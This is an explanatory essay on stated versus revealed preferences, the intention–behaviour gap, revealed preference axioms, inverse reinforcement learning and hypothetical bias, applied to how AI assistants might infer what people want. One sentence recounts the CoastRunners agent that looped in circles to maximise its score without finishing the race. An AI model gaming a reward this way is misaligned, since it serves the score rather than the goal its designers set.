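# Stated and revealed preferences and the intention–behaviour gap

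## What people say they want, what they intend and what they do

People often fail to do what they say they want to do, or what they intend to do. Psychologists call the shortfall between intentions and actions the intention–behaviour gap. Economists study a similar problem, the difference between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from the person's actual choices. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, trace psychological research on attitudes and behaviour back more than 90 years and research on intentions about 50. The economic theory of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. People who build AI systems have taken up the question more recently, because a system that acts for someone needs a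 way to find out what that person wants.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a survey at one company in which two-thirds of respondents said they were saving less than they ideally would. A third of this group planned to raise their contributions to the company's savings plan within two months, but almost none did. It is harder to say whether they wanted to save more, because the answer depends on whether we go by their plans or their contributions.

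### Attitude, stated preference, goal, intention, choice

A man's attitude to red meat is his overall evaluation of eating it or avoiding it. Psychologists usually measure it by asking him to complete a phrase such as "My avoiding red meat is…" on a scale from bad to good. He can strongly favour avoiding it without planning to. A stated preference compares options, as when he says in a survey that he would choose bean stew over steak if they cost the same. A goal is an outcome he wants, such as lower cholesterol. An intention is an instruction he gives himself, for example to eat no red meat from Monday to Friday. A choice is what he does when the options are in front of him, such as ordering steak on Tuesday despite that intention.

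Goals and intentions overlap in ordinary speech, but psychologists use two terms to distinguish them. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) define a goal intention as a self-instruction to achieve an outcome and a behavioural intention as a self-instruction to perform a particular action towards it. "I intend to get fit" is a goal intention, while "I intend to exercise five times a week" is a behavioural intention, which is much easier to study because a researcher can count the sessions. An intention also has a level (five sessions) and a degree of commitment, so two people can intend to do the same five sessions with very different determination. The definitions that Conner and Norman collect differ on whether intention itself comes in degrees. The American Psychological Association's dictionary defines it as a prior conscious decision, which a person has either made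 or not. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, intentions indicate how hard people are willing to try, which can vary by degree. Most studies ask people how far they agree with a sentence like "I intend to do X", which suits Ajzen's definition better than the dictionary's.

Economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences by the setting. Stated preference methods, as Hanley and Czajkowski explain for environmental economics, use choices that people make in controlled hypothetical settings, while revealed preference methods use what people do in actual markets. Hypothetical settings are useful for goods that have no market, such as a cleaner lake. In contingent valuation, a survey technique that OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* sets out, researchers describe an imaginary market for such a good and ask people what they would do in it. The OECD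 calls the answers "intended future behaviour", so a stated preference can come close to an intention. The two still differ, because someone who says they would pay $20 for a cleaner lake has no way to buy one and so hasn't instructed themselves to pay.

A revealed preference is inferred from a choice, and the inference can be wrong. The man who ordered steak may not prefer it, since he may have forgotten his plan or the stew may have run out. Beshears and colleagues call a person's true interests normative preferences, and say economists usually assume that revealed preferences represent these too. They think the assumption is reasonable for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla but doubtful for a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Surveys found that workers on average thought their employer's shares were less risky than a diversified fund,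 so her choice may reveal mostly confusion about risk.

### How to read the numbers

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation between them. Suppose five people rate their intention to go to the gym as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and over the following fortnight they go 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4 times, in that order. The correlation between intention and visits is 0.5. The two people with the strongest intentions go most often, but the person with the weakest intention goes more often than the person in the middle.

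Explained variance is the share of the differences in behaviour that a predictor accounts for. With one predictor, it equals the correlation squared, here 0.25. The same five people made three visits on average, and the squared differences between their visits and that average add up to 10. The squared errors of the best straight-line prediction from their ratings add up to 7.5. The ratings therefore account for 2.5 out of 10, or 25 percent, and leave 75 percent unexplained.

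Intentions can be useful for predicting behaviour even when they explain only a small share of its variance. Conner and Norman report an average correlation (r) of .42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, which is about 18 percent of the variance. If half of a group intended to act and half of the group acted, an r of .42 would mean that 71 of every 100 people who intended to act did so, compared with 29 of every 100 others.

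Researchers measure the intention–behaviour gap either as the variance in behaviour that intentions leave unexplained or as the share of intenders who do not act. To find that share, they sort people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. Sheeran and Webb call those who intended to act but did not "inclined abstainers". The two measures can differ widely, because a correlation measures whether people with stronger intentions do more, not whether they do as much as they intended. If everyone in a group went to the gym exactly half as often as they intended, the correlation would be 1, leaving no variance unexplained, but nobody would have done what they intended.

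Effect size d is used mostly in experiments, where researchers change something for one group and not for another. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically are from their group's average. If one group goes to the gym five times on average and the other four times, with a standard deviation of two, d is 0.5. If visits follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the first group go more often than the average member of the second. With no effect, it would be 50 percent.

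Conner and Norman use the labels of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who counted an r of .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. The corresponding values of d are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. These labels are conventions, and a small effect on something like vaccination can matter a good deal. More importantly, intentions may predict behaviour well because both follow from something else, such as habit or free time. A high r therefore does not show how much behaviour would change if the intention changed, which only an experiment can establish.

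### Why the designers of AI systems must choose their evidence

Value learning means building an AI system that uses evidence to infer what people want, instead of relying on a programmer to specify it. Often the system infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much people want it. Hand-written rules can produce odd behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the racing game CoastRunners, in which an artificial agent learned to maximise its score by looping in circles and never finished the race.

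If a system learns from people, its designers don't have to write the whole rule, but they do have to choose which human evidence to use. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) presents a method that uses stated comparisons between pairs of alternatives. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

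What people say and what they do can both be misleading evidence of what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled that out but did not think to mention it. A record of past bookings might have prevented the mistake. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. A system that uses both kinds of evidence still needs a method for weighing them when they conflict, and that method will rest on assumptions about how far to trust each.

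Designers must also decide what the system should aim at. Gabriel lists six candidates: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values. The aim can differ from the evidence the system relies on. For example, a designer may want a system to serve a person's interests and still think that the person's choices are the best evidence of those interests. Beshears and colleagues take roughly this approach, using behaviour to infer normative preferences without assuming that the two are the same. Gabriel warns that data cannot settle the aim, because people may be mistaken both in what they do and in what they believe.

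Researchers do not always keep these things apart. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about values and preferences. Papers also differ on whether comparisons count as stated or revealed preferences. Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, discusses such training under the heading of revealed preferences, whereas *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* calls pairwise comparisons stated. A sensible test is whether the person lives with the result, as a user does after picking an answer and acting on it. A rater who only marks one answer as better has stated a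 preference.

### Ana's ten evenings

In an invented example, Ana says she wants to go to the gym on five evenings out of ten, but she goes on two. Going on five evenings is her stated preference, and it is also her intention if she tells herself to do it. Her two visits are choices, and so, presumably, are most of the eight evenings she doesn't go. She falls three visits short of what she said she wanted, completing 40 percent of it. Whether she counts as an inclined abstainer depends on how many visits a researcher requires. She would count as one if the researcher required all five, but not if any visit was enough.

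Suppose an AI scheduling assistant has to decide how many of Ana's next ten evenings to keep free for the gym. Someone who relies on what people do will say that her two visits show how much she wants to go, given the effort it takes, and that the assistant should plan for two. Someone who relies on what people say will answer that she wants to go five times, and that the three missed evenings are failures the assistant should help her avoid. Someone who treats both words and actions as fallible evidence will say that the assistant must estimate her preference from the two together, allowing for the ways each tends to mislead. Someone who relies on neither will say that a count of evenings can't settle the question, because the answer depends on Ana's values and reasons, or on what is good for her.

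Someone who relies on neither stated nor revealed preferences can still use the data on both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of these and can serve as a proxy for them, but should not be the target of alignment.

### Where the four positions part

Part of the disagreement is about facts, including how often people carry out their intentions and whether their failures are random or follow a pattern that a system could learn. Another factual question is whether setting a goal changes what a person does or only records a wish. The same question applies to if-then plans, which tie an action to a cue ("if I leave work on Tuesday, then I will go straight to the gym"). If such a plan took Ana from two visits to four and nothing else in her life changed, it would be hard to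 maintain that her two visits had shown all that she wanted. Each side also has to account for the record of what happened when systems learned from people's words or from their choices.

Other questions are theoretical. Ana's two visits fit equally well with her liking the gym a little and reliably acting on it, or liking it a lot and usually failing to go. Can a learner that sees only the visits distinguish these cases, and if not, what else would it need to know or assume? Her stated five may also be a constructed preference, meaning one she formed while answering the question. If so, she might have said three if asked after a long day at work, and it is unclear whether there was a definite number for the assistant to find.

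Measurement alone cannot determine whether a person's plans or actions should have authority. Ana might be fully informed, say every Sunday that she will go five times, and still go only twice. The assistant's designers would then have to decide whether to treat her Sunday plan or her choice to stay at home on Wednesday as what she wants.

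## The case for learning from what people do

When Ana says on Sunday that she wants to go to the gym on five evenings, she doesn't have to give anything up. On Wednesday she has to give up either the exercise or an evening at home. People who think AI systems should learn from choices start from this difference. In a survey, Ana can say she wants more exercise, more rest and more time with her friends. She rarely has time for all three in one evening, so how she spends it shows how she ranks them when she has to choose.

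Choices can also reveal preferences that people aren't aware of. Ana may not realise how much she dislikes walking to the gym in the rain, but she will probably go less on wet evenings. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) points out that demonstrating something is sometimes easier than specifying it, and asks what a person is optimising when they ride a bicycle. Most cyclists couldn't answer, but a learner could watch them ride. Learning from choices also relies less on candour. Ana might tell a doctor or an assistant that she wants to exercise five times because it sounds like the right answer, but she is unlikely to make three extra trips to the gym just to keep up the impression.

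Choices are also plentiful, because shops, calendars and phones record them as a by-product of ordinary life, whereas someone has to write, run and interpret a survey. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues for learning values from demonstrations partly because value surveys need too much human supervision to work on a large scale. None of this proves that a system will learn more from choices than from words, which is the question that motivated Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries.

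The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known statement of this view in AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He reasons that a machine can't observe preferences directly, so it has to infer them from something it can observe, and he thinks human choices make this possible. He allows that the connection between choices and preferences may be very complicated, so he isn't committed to the view that people always choose what they prefer.

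### Revealed preference theory

A utility function gives each bundle of goods a number, which is higher for bundles that a person prefers. Economists had long used such functions without being able to observe them. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to start from purchases instead, to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). It is less clear how far Samuelson wanted to go. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) argues that from around the middle of 1938 he favoured a theory of choice based on ordinal utility, in which the numbers only rank the options.

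In this theory, a shopper who buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B reveals that she prefers A. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she must then never buy B when she can afford A.

Suppose Ben and Carla each spend $10 a week on coffee and pastries. In the first week a coffee costs $1 and a pastry $2, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

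| | Week 1: coffee $1, pastry $2 | Week 2: coffee $2, pastry $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben buys | 8 coffees, 1 pastry | 4 coffees, 2 pastries |
| Cost of Ben's other bundle at this week's prices | $8 | $17 |
| Carla buys | 2 coffees, 4 pastries | 4 coffees, 2 pastries |
| Cost of Carla's other bundle at this week's prices | $8 | $8 |

Ben passes. In week 1 he buys eight coffees and one pastry when he could have had four coffees and two pastries for $8, so he reveals that he prefers the first bundle. In week 2 he buys the four coffees and two pastries, but his first bundle would then have cost $17, so he hasn't contradicted himself. Carla fails. In week 1 she turns down four coffees and two pastries, which she could afford, and in week 2 she buys them although she could have had her first bundle for $8. No fixed ranking in which more is better can explain both her purchases.

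The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time. With more goods, a shopper could reveal that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A without reversing any pair. In 1950, the economist Hendrik Houthakker therefore proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such cycles of any length. According to the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*, a demand function (a rule for what someone buys at any given prices and budget) can come from a ranking of bundles if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom.

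The generalised axiom, usually shortened to GARP, also allows for ties. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it with two relations. A shopper who buys A when B costs the same or less reveals that A is at least as good as B for her. If B costs less, she reveals that A is better. Her purchases violate GARP if a chain of "at least as good" comparisons runs from A to some bundle Z, but she has also revealed that Z is better than A. Carla's purchases violate it with the shortest possible chain.

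Anyone who maximises a utility function, and always gets more utility from having more, will satisfy GARP, because a violation would mean that some bundle was better than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best that the shopper could afford. The function can be continuous, rise whenever the shopper gets more of any good, and be concave, which roughly means that extra units never add more than earlier ones did. An economist can therefore test whether a shopper's purchases fit the theory using only the purchases themselves. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the test is a simple linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

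For Ben, we can write such a function down. Let c be the number of coffees and p the number of pastries, and let his utility be the smaller of these two numbers:

c + 2p − 8 and 2c + p − 10

Ben's week 1 bundle scores 2 and his week 2 bundle scores 0. Any bundle that costs $10 or less in week 1 has c + 2p of at most 10, so it can't score more than 2. Any bundle that costs $10 or less in week 2 has 2c + p of at most 10, so it can't score more than 0. Ben therefore bought the highest-scoring bundle he could afford in both weeks. Dziewulski and colleagues' proof builds the function in the same way, with one formula for each purchase and the lowest result as the utility. No such function can fit Carla's purchases, because her first bundle would have to score both higher and lower than her second.

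Carla's inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that she chooses at random. Afriat later proposed a measure of how far purchases fall short of consistency. Each week, Carla could have bought the other week's bundle for $8 of her $10, so her purchases fit the theory if we allow her to waste 20 percent of her budget. The measure is useful for a system that learns from real people, because a long enough record of their choices will often contain some inconsistency.

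Passing the test still leaves some of Ben's preferences unknown. His two purchases don't show whether he would rather have ten coffees or ten pastries, and many utility functions fit both purchases equally well. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that finite data on choices can leave the underlying ranking undetermined even when they satisfy the axioms. The theory also has to assume that people want more. Otherwise, a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases, and no data could count against the theory.

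### From choices to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function and learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that this behaviour is optimal. They use a Markov decision process, which models the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them and the chances that each action leads to each new situation. For Ana, the situations might be tired and rested evenings, and the actions might be going to the gym and staying at home. Going tonight could make her more tired tomorrow, so the model has to account for later evenings too.

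The central condition is much like the one for shoppers. A reward function explains Ana's behaviour if, in every situation, no other action would lead to more expected reward over time than the one she takes. Ng and Russell describe all the reward functions that satisfy this condition and give three algorithms for finding one. Two of the algorithms require knowing what the person would do in every situation. The third needs only a sample of observed behaviour, which is closer to what an assistant would have.

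The set is large and always includes a reward function that gives every outcome zero, because all behaviour is then equally good. This is the same problem as the shopper who is indifferent to everything, and Ng and Russell deal with it by favouring reward functions that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* describes later criteria, such as choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. The learner's answer then depends partly on the criterion, so two learners using different criteria could watch Ana for the same ten evenings and infer different rewards.

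Most people also don't behave optimally. If Ana's ten evenings were all alike and she always took the better option, she would go every time or never, unless she was exactly indifferent. Many researchers therefore use the noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random. If one of two options is better by one unit, a person picks it 73 percent of the time with a β of 1 and 95 percent with a β of 3.

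With two options, the formula becomes simple enough to work backwards:

ln(probability of gym ÷ probability of home) = β × (value of gym − value of home)

Ana went on two evenings and stayed at home on eight, so the left-hand side is ln(2/8), or about −1.39. If we set β to 1, the gym is worth about 1.39 units less to her than staying at home. Any other positive β would change the size of this number but not its sign. On this model Ana prefers staying at home, and an assistant that relied on it would expect her to go twice in the next ten evenings and would keep two evenings free.

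Ten evenings is not much evidence. If Ana were indifferent and went with a probability of one half each evening, she would still go twice or less in about 5 percent of ten-evening samples. Twenty visits in a hundred evenings would give the same estimate of −1.39 with far less uncertainty. Because such choices are abundant, an assistant with access to her calendar could collect a hundred evenings without asking her anything.

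The estimate also covers only the choice between going to the gym and staying at home on an average evening, with the journey, the tiredness and the weather included. It doesn't show that Ana cares little about being fit. Even if she had gone on five evenings, as she said she wanted, the estimate would have been ln(5/5) = 0, meaning indifference between going and staying at home. A better model would let the value of going vary from evening to evening. If both of her visits came on days when she left work early, the assistant could learn to keep those evenings free, which might help her more than an estimate of the average.

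The more serious problem is that the model treats Ana's departures from her best option as random. If she regularly stays on the sofa against her better judgement, the model will count this as a preference for the sofa. Separating preferences from errors requires assumptions beyond the behavioural data. Someone who relies on choices can reply that every method needs assumptions, and that this model's are written in a formula that anyone can check against new evenings. But even if Ana makes two visits in the next ten evenings, as predicted, that won't show why she stayed at home on the other eight.

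### Learning several values at once

A single reward function doesn't show which values led someone to act. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* (2026) presents a method that separates them by giving each value its own reward, so an action can score well on one and badly on another. A person's value system is then represented as the weights they put on these rewards. The method must learn both what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. It uses demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions.

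The researchers tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the driving simulation, the values were correlated, which made their weights harder to learn. If the fastest route usually also uses the least fuel, for example, a driver who takes it could care about either speed or fuel. The learner can separate the two only by using journeys where they conflict.

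This is a real advance on learning one undivided reward, but it offers little insight into the intention–behaviour gap. The researchers supply the list of values in advance and assume that these values mainly guide the agents' behaviour. Ana is a hard case because her behaviour may not follow her values in this way.

Revealed preference theory also influences AI systems that aren't trained on everyday behaviour. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They argue that the usual ways of training language models on human feedback rest on revealed preference theory, which AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives. Although raters only state their preferences, developers often treat each judgement as a noisy choice of the better answer.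 Developers therefore adopt the theory's assumptions without its main advantage, which is that people have to give something up when they make real choices.

### Sen's objection: duty, norms and commitment

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, meaning that they choose something they expect to leave them worse off than an available alternative. Suppose Ana stays at home some evenings because she has promised to look after a neighbour's child. She may get no pleasure from it and would be glad if someone else offered. Under the noisy-choice model, those evenings would still count as evidence that she prefers being at home. Sen objected that economists use "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes that person better off, although the two differ when someone acts from commitment.

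*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) makes a related point about politics. Someone who joins a riot against the government obviously would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may have joined because he thinks it is dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Ana's choices can mislead in the same way. Staying at home on Wednesday shows, almost by definition, that she would rather do that than go out, but it doesn't show why. To help her, an assistant needs some idea of the reason.

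Defenders can reply that duties belong in a person's preferences along with everything else that moves them to act. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, though a critic of revealed preference theory, similarly understands preferences in economics as total rankings, which take in everything the person thinks relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. If so, we can still infer Ana's preference from her choice, given what she believes, but we can't infer that the choice was good for her.

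I think this reply works for predicting what Ana will do, but how well it works for an assistant depends on the assistant's purpose.

If its job is to help her live as she decides, it should count her promise to the neighbour. It should leave those evenings out if its job is to promote her own welfare, because they are misleading evidence of it, but it can't identify them from a record of evenings alone.

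Norms raise a difficulty for the axioms themselves. In an example of Sen's, a guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one left. The guest has chosen an apple over nothing and nothing over an apple, which looks like Carla's reversal, but the guest is only being polite. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. This is sensible here, but if we can redescribe the options whenever someone seems inconsistent, no choices will fail the test. We need an independent reason to think the difference matters to the guest, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the guest.

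### Hausman's objection: choices depend on beliefs

Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only if we also know what the person believes. Suppose Ana would prefer to go to the gym on Wednesday but stays at home because she wrongly thinks it closes early that day. She would also have stayed at home if she had known the correct opening hours but preferred the sofa.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. The learner uses a model of what each action leads to, and it usually assumes that the person shares that model. An assistant that knows the gym is open will therefore take Ana's evening at home as evidence that she doesn't want to go. It could try to estimate her beliefs as well, but then it would have to infer both her beliefs and her preferences from each choice.

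*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes to the objection that economists describing the options need to take some account of what is in people's minds, but argues that they can still understand preferences in terms of choice. On this approach, since Ana didn't think the gym was available on Wednesday, she didn't choose between the gym and home. We should leave that evening out of the count because it isn't evidence of how she ranks the two.

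Hausman replies that we can then no longer observe what people are choosing between. Two people who both stay at home may have made different choices, depending on which options each thought were available. This matters more for an assistant than for an economist who studies thousands of shoppers, whose odd mistakes may average out. If three of Ana's eight evenings at home came from the same mistake about opening hours, excluding them would leave two visits in seven evenings and move the estimate from −1.39 to ln(2/5), or about −0.92. The assistant can make that correction only if it finds out what she believed. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent philosophical defences of the theory, including Thoma's.

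In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend relying on choices because economic models are there to explain them. They oppose using evidence from psychology and neuroscience to reject those models, or to replace the utility that explains choices with a "true utility" based on what makes people happy. In their view, if a psychological theory predicts different choices than an economic model does, economists can test it on choices, and otherwise they don't need it.

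This is a strong argument about how to test predictions, but an assistant has to do more than predict. Two theories may both predict that Ana will go to the gym twice, though according to one she is content with that and according to the other she wishes she went more. An economist who only wants to forecast gym attendance can ignore this difference, but it matters to the assistant, which should leave Ana alone if she is content and help her go if she wishes she went more.

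The dispute is partly about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental phenomena, which scientists can infer from their effects much as they infer electrons. On this view, −1.39 is a hypothesis about Ana, and her saying that she wants to go more often could count against it. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only a way of redescribing what people do, so for them the number summarises Ana's ten evenings and what she says can't show that it is wrong.

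## The case for learning from what people say

Asking Ana is the obvious way to find out whether she is content with two visits or wishes she went more. People who think AI systems should learn from what people say start with cases like this, where one honest answer could settle a question that many more evenings of observation might leave open.

People can also say what they would choose between options that nobody has faced. Economists have tried to use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to infer how much people value a longer life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, object that the people who take such jobs aren't typical, and that people are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. They used a survey that gave Americans pairs of completed life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied the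 age at death from 60 to 90, along with income, hardship at work and other details. Nobody will ever have to make that choice, but the answers show how much income people say they would give up for extra years.

Ana can also give her reasons. She could tell the assistant in a sentence whether she missed an evening because of the neighbour's child, a mistake about opening hours or the temptation to stay on the sofa.

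She can also report regret. If she says on Thursday that she wishes she had gone to the gym on Wednesday, that tells the assistant something it couldn't learn from her choice alone. The assistant should also ask her after the evenings when she does go, because she may regret missing dinner with her friends. If she regretted most of her evenings at home and hardly any at the gym, it would be harder to argue that she prefers staying at home.

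### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or act on a particular first-order desire. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stop taking the drug. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Both take the drug, so someone who saw only their behaviour would infer the same preference for both.

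Ana may be a little like the first addict. On Wednesday she wants to stay on the sofa, but she also wishes this desire didn't move her. Defenders of stated preferences can say that the second desire better reflects what she really wants, because she endorses it when she thinks about it. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Ana might disapprove of her wish to be keener on exercise if she came to think it was vanity. Frankfurt thought a person could end this regress by committing herself decisively to one desire.

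Whoever is right, an assistant will mostly have to rely on what Ana says to learn which of her desires she endorses. Some behaviour also shows which desires a person endorses, such as signing up to pay a penalty for missed sessions, but few people do this.

### How researchers ask

*Behavioral anomalies in contingent values and actual choices* traces the first use of contingent valuation to 1963, when Davis used questionnaires to value hunting in the Maine woods. Researchers now commonly ask a single yes-or-no question, which Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, describe as a hypothetical referendum. Suppose we ask three groups of 100 households whether they would vote to clean up a lake, with each household paying $10 in the first group, $20 in the second and $40 in the third. Sixty households say yes at $10, 40 at $20 and 10 at $40. About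 20 percent of households would therefore pay $10 but not $20, another 30 percent would pay $20 but not $40, and 10 percent would pay $40. If we count each household at the highest of these prices it would accept, and the rest at zero, the average is $2 + $6 + $4, or $12. This is a cautious estimate, since a household that accepts $20 might also have accepted $35.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature is worth. Here is one small task:

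| | Gym A | Gym B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from home | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Monthly fee | $50 | $30 |

Suppose 73 of 100 people choose gym A. When we raise its fee to $70 and ask another 100 people, only 50 choose it. We can use the noisy-choice model with β set to 1, so that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference in value between the gyms. Let T be the value of a walk that is 20 minutes shorter and m the value of a dollar:

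T − 20m = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

T − 40m = ln(50/50) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20m = 1, so m is 0.05 and T is 2. The willingness to pay for the shorter walk is T divided by m, or $40 a month. Any other positive β would give the same answer, because changing β rescales T and m by the same factor. Real experiments vary more features over more tasks, and often let people choose neither option.

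People can also say what they want in their own words. Ellis and Huang point out that written instructions can in principle be as precise as we like, unlike a short record of choices. In their experiment, people spent at least a minute describing how an AI agent should choose between lotteries for them, and could look back at their own earlier choices as they wrote. These instructions predicted their later choices slightly less well than the earlier choices did. But when an AI system wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. This suggests that words can convey the information but that people find it hard to express. An interview might help, because a language model could ask the traveller about layovers before it bought the ticket.

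People have also written a lot about what they want without anyone asking them, and language models learn from it. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same life stories as their human respondents and estimated that it picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. They compared the model's picks only with other stated choices, so the result can't show whether people would live by their answers. The correlation between two people's choices over the same stories was only 0.22, so knowing what most people prefer doesn't tell us much about what one person, such as Ana, prefers.

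### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the payment or choice is real. To measure it, researchers typically ask people what they would pay for something, and then have the same people or a second group pay real money for it. They divide the hypothetical amount by the real one, so a ratio of 2 means the stated amount was twice the amount paid.

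List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated how much they valued goods by a factor of about three on average. The factor depended on whether the good was public or private, and on whether researchers asked what people would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up.

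Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the evidence for a difference between paying and accepting was weak. List and Gallet had only eight results about accepting money, and two of them came from a single study with ratios at least 17 times the average of the rest. That study also used different methods for the hypothetical and real values. Murphy and colleagues therefore kept only studies of willingness to pay that used the same method for both. This left 28 studies and 83 ratios of hypothetical to real value, ranging from 0.76 to about 25. The mean was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because at least half the results showed an overstatement of 35 percent or less while a few very large ones raised the mean. A system that divided every stated amount by 2.6 would overcorrect more often than not.

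Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the amount people named, but their estimates of how fast it grew differ. In one of their models, the ratio is 1.84 for a stated value of $7.18 and 2.59 for $26.55. Elsewhere they put it at about 1 for $10 and 2 for $32.50. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, because exaggerating itself makes the stated amount larger. A larger meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstated values by a factor of two on average.

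Choice experiments have the problem too, though less uniformly. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that slightly more than half of the studies that tested for bias found a clear one, nearly twice as many as found it negligible. The direction of the bias also varies. People usually say they would pay more for goods than they actually do, but most studies of travel find that they say they would pay less to save time than they actually do.

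### Testing a survey against real votes

Some Swiss municipalities used to let residents vote on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to check what people say in surveys. Some years after the votes, they asked Swiss respondents to judge invented applicants who differed in characteristics such as their country of origin. They then compared how much each characteristic changed support in the survey and in the votes. The most accurate version of the survey, which showed respondents two applicants side by side, gave estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

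This is impressive, but it tests how characteristics affect support, not how much support there is. If respondents had been 20 points more generous than voters to every applicant, the effects could still have matched. Haghani and colleagues describe a similar split in research on goods and travel. Hypothetical choices give roughly the same trade-offs between features as real choices, but are less reliable for total willingness to pay and market shares.

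An assistant could apply this to Ana by trusting her stated preference for swimming over running more than her claim that she will go to the gym five times. However, voting on someone else's citizenship requires very little of the voter, while each gym visit takes up one of Ana's evenings.

### Why statements mislead

Answering an ordinary survey doesn't commit people to spending any money, so they have little reason to consider their budget or think very hard. Some also have a reason to mislead. If they think a company is using the survey to set a price, they may exaggerate how much they care about price. Drivers may say they wouldn't use a toll road because they hope it won't be built.

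When a question has a moral side, people may choose the answer that makes them look good. Haghani and colleagues describe a study in which people said they would pay more than others would for products like organic beef and environmentally friendly dishwashing liquid. They can't all be more generous than average, so asking what other people would pay may give a more realistic figure.

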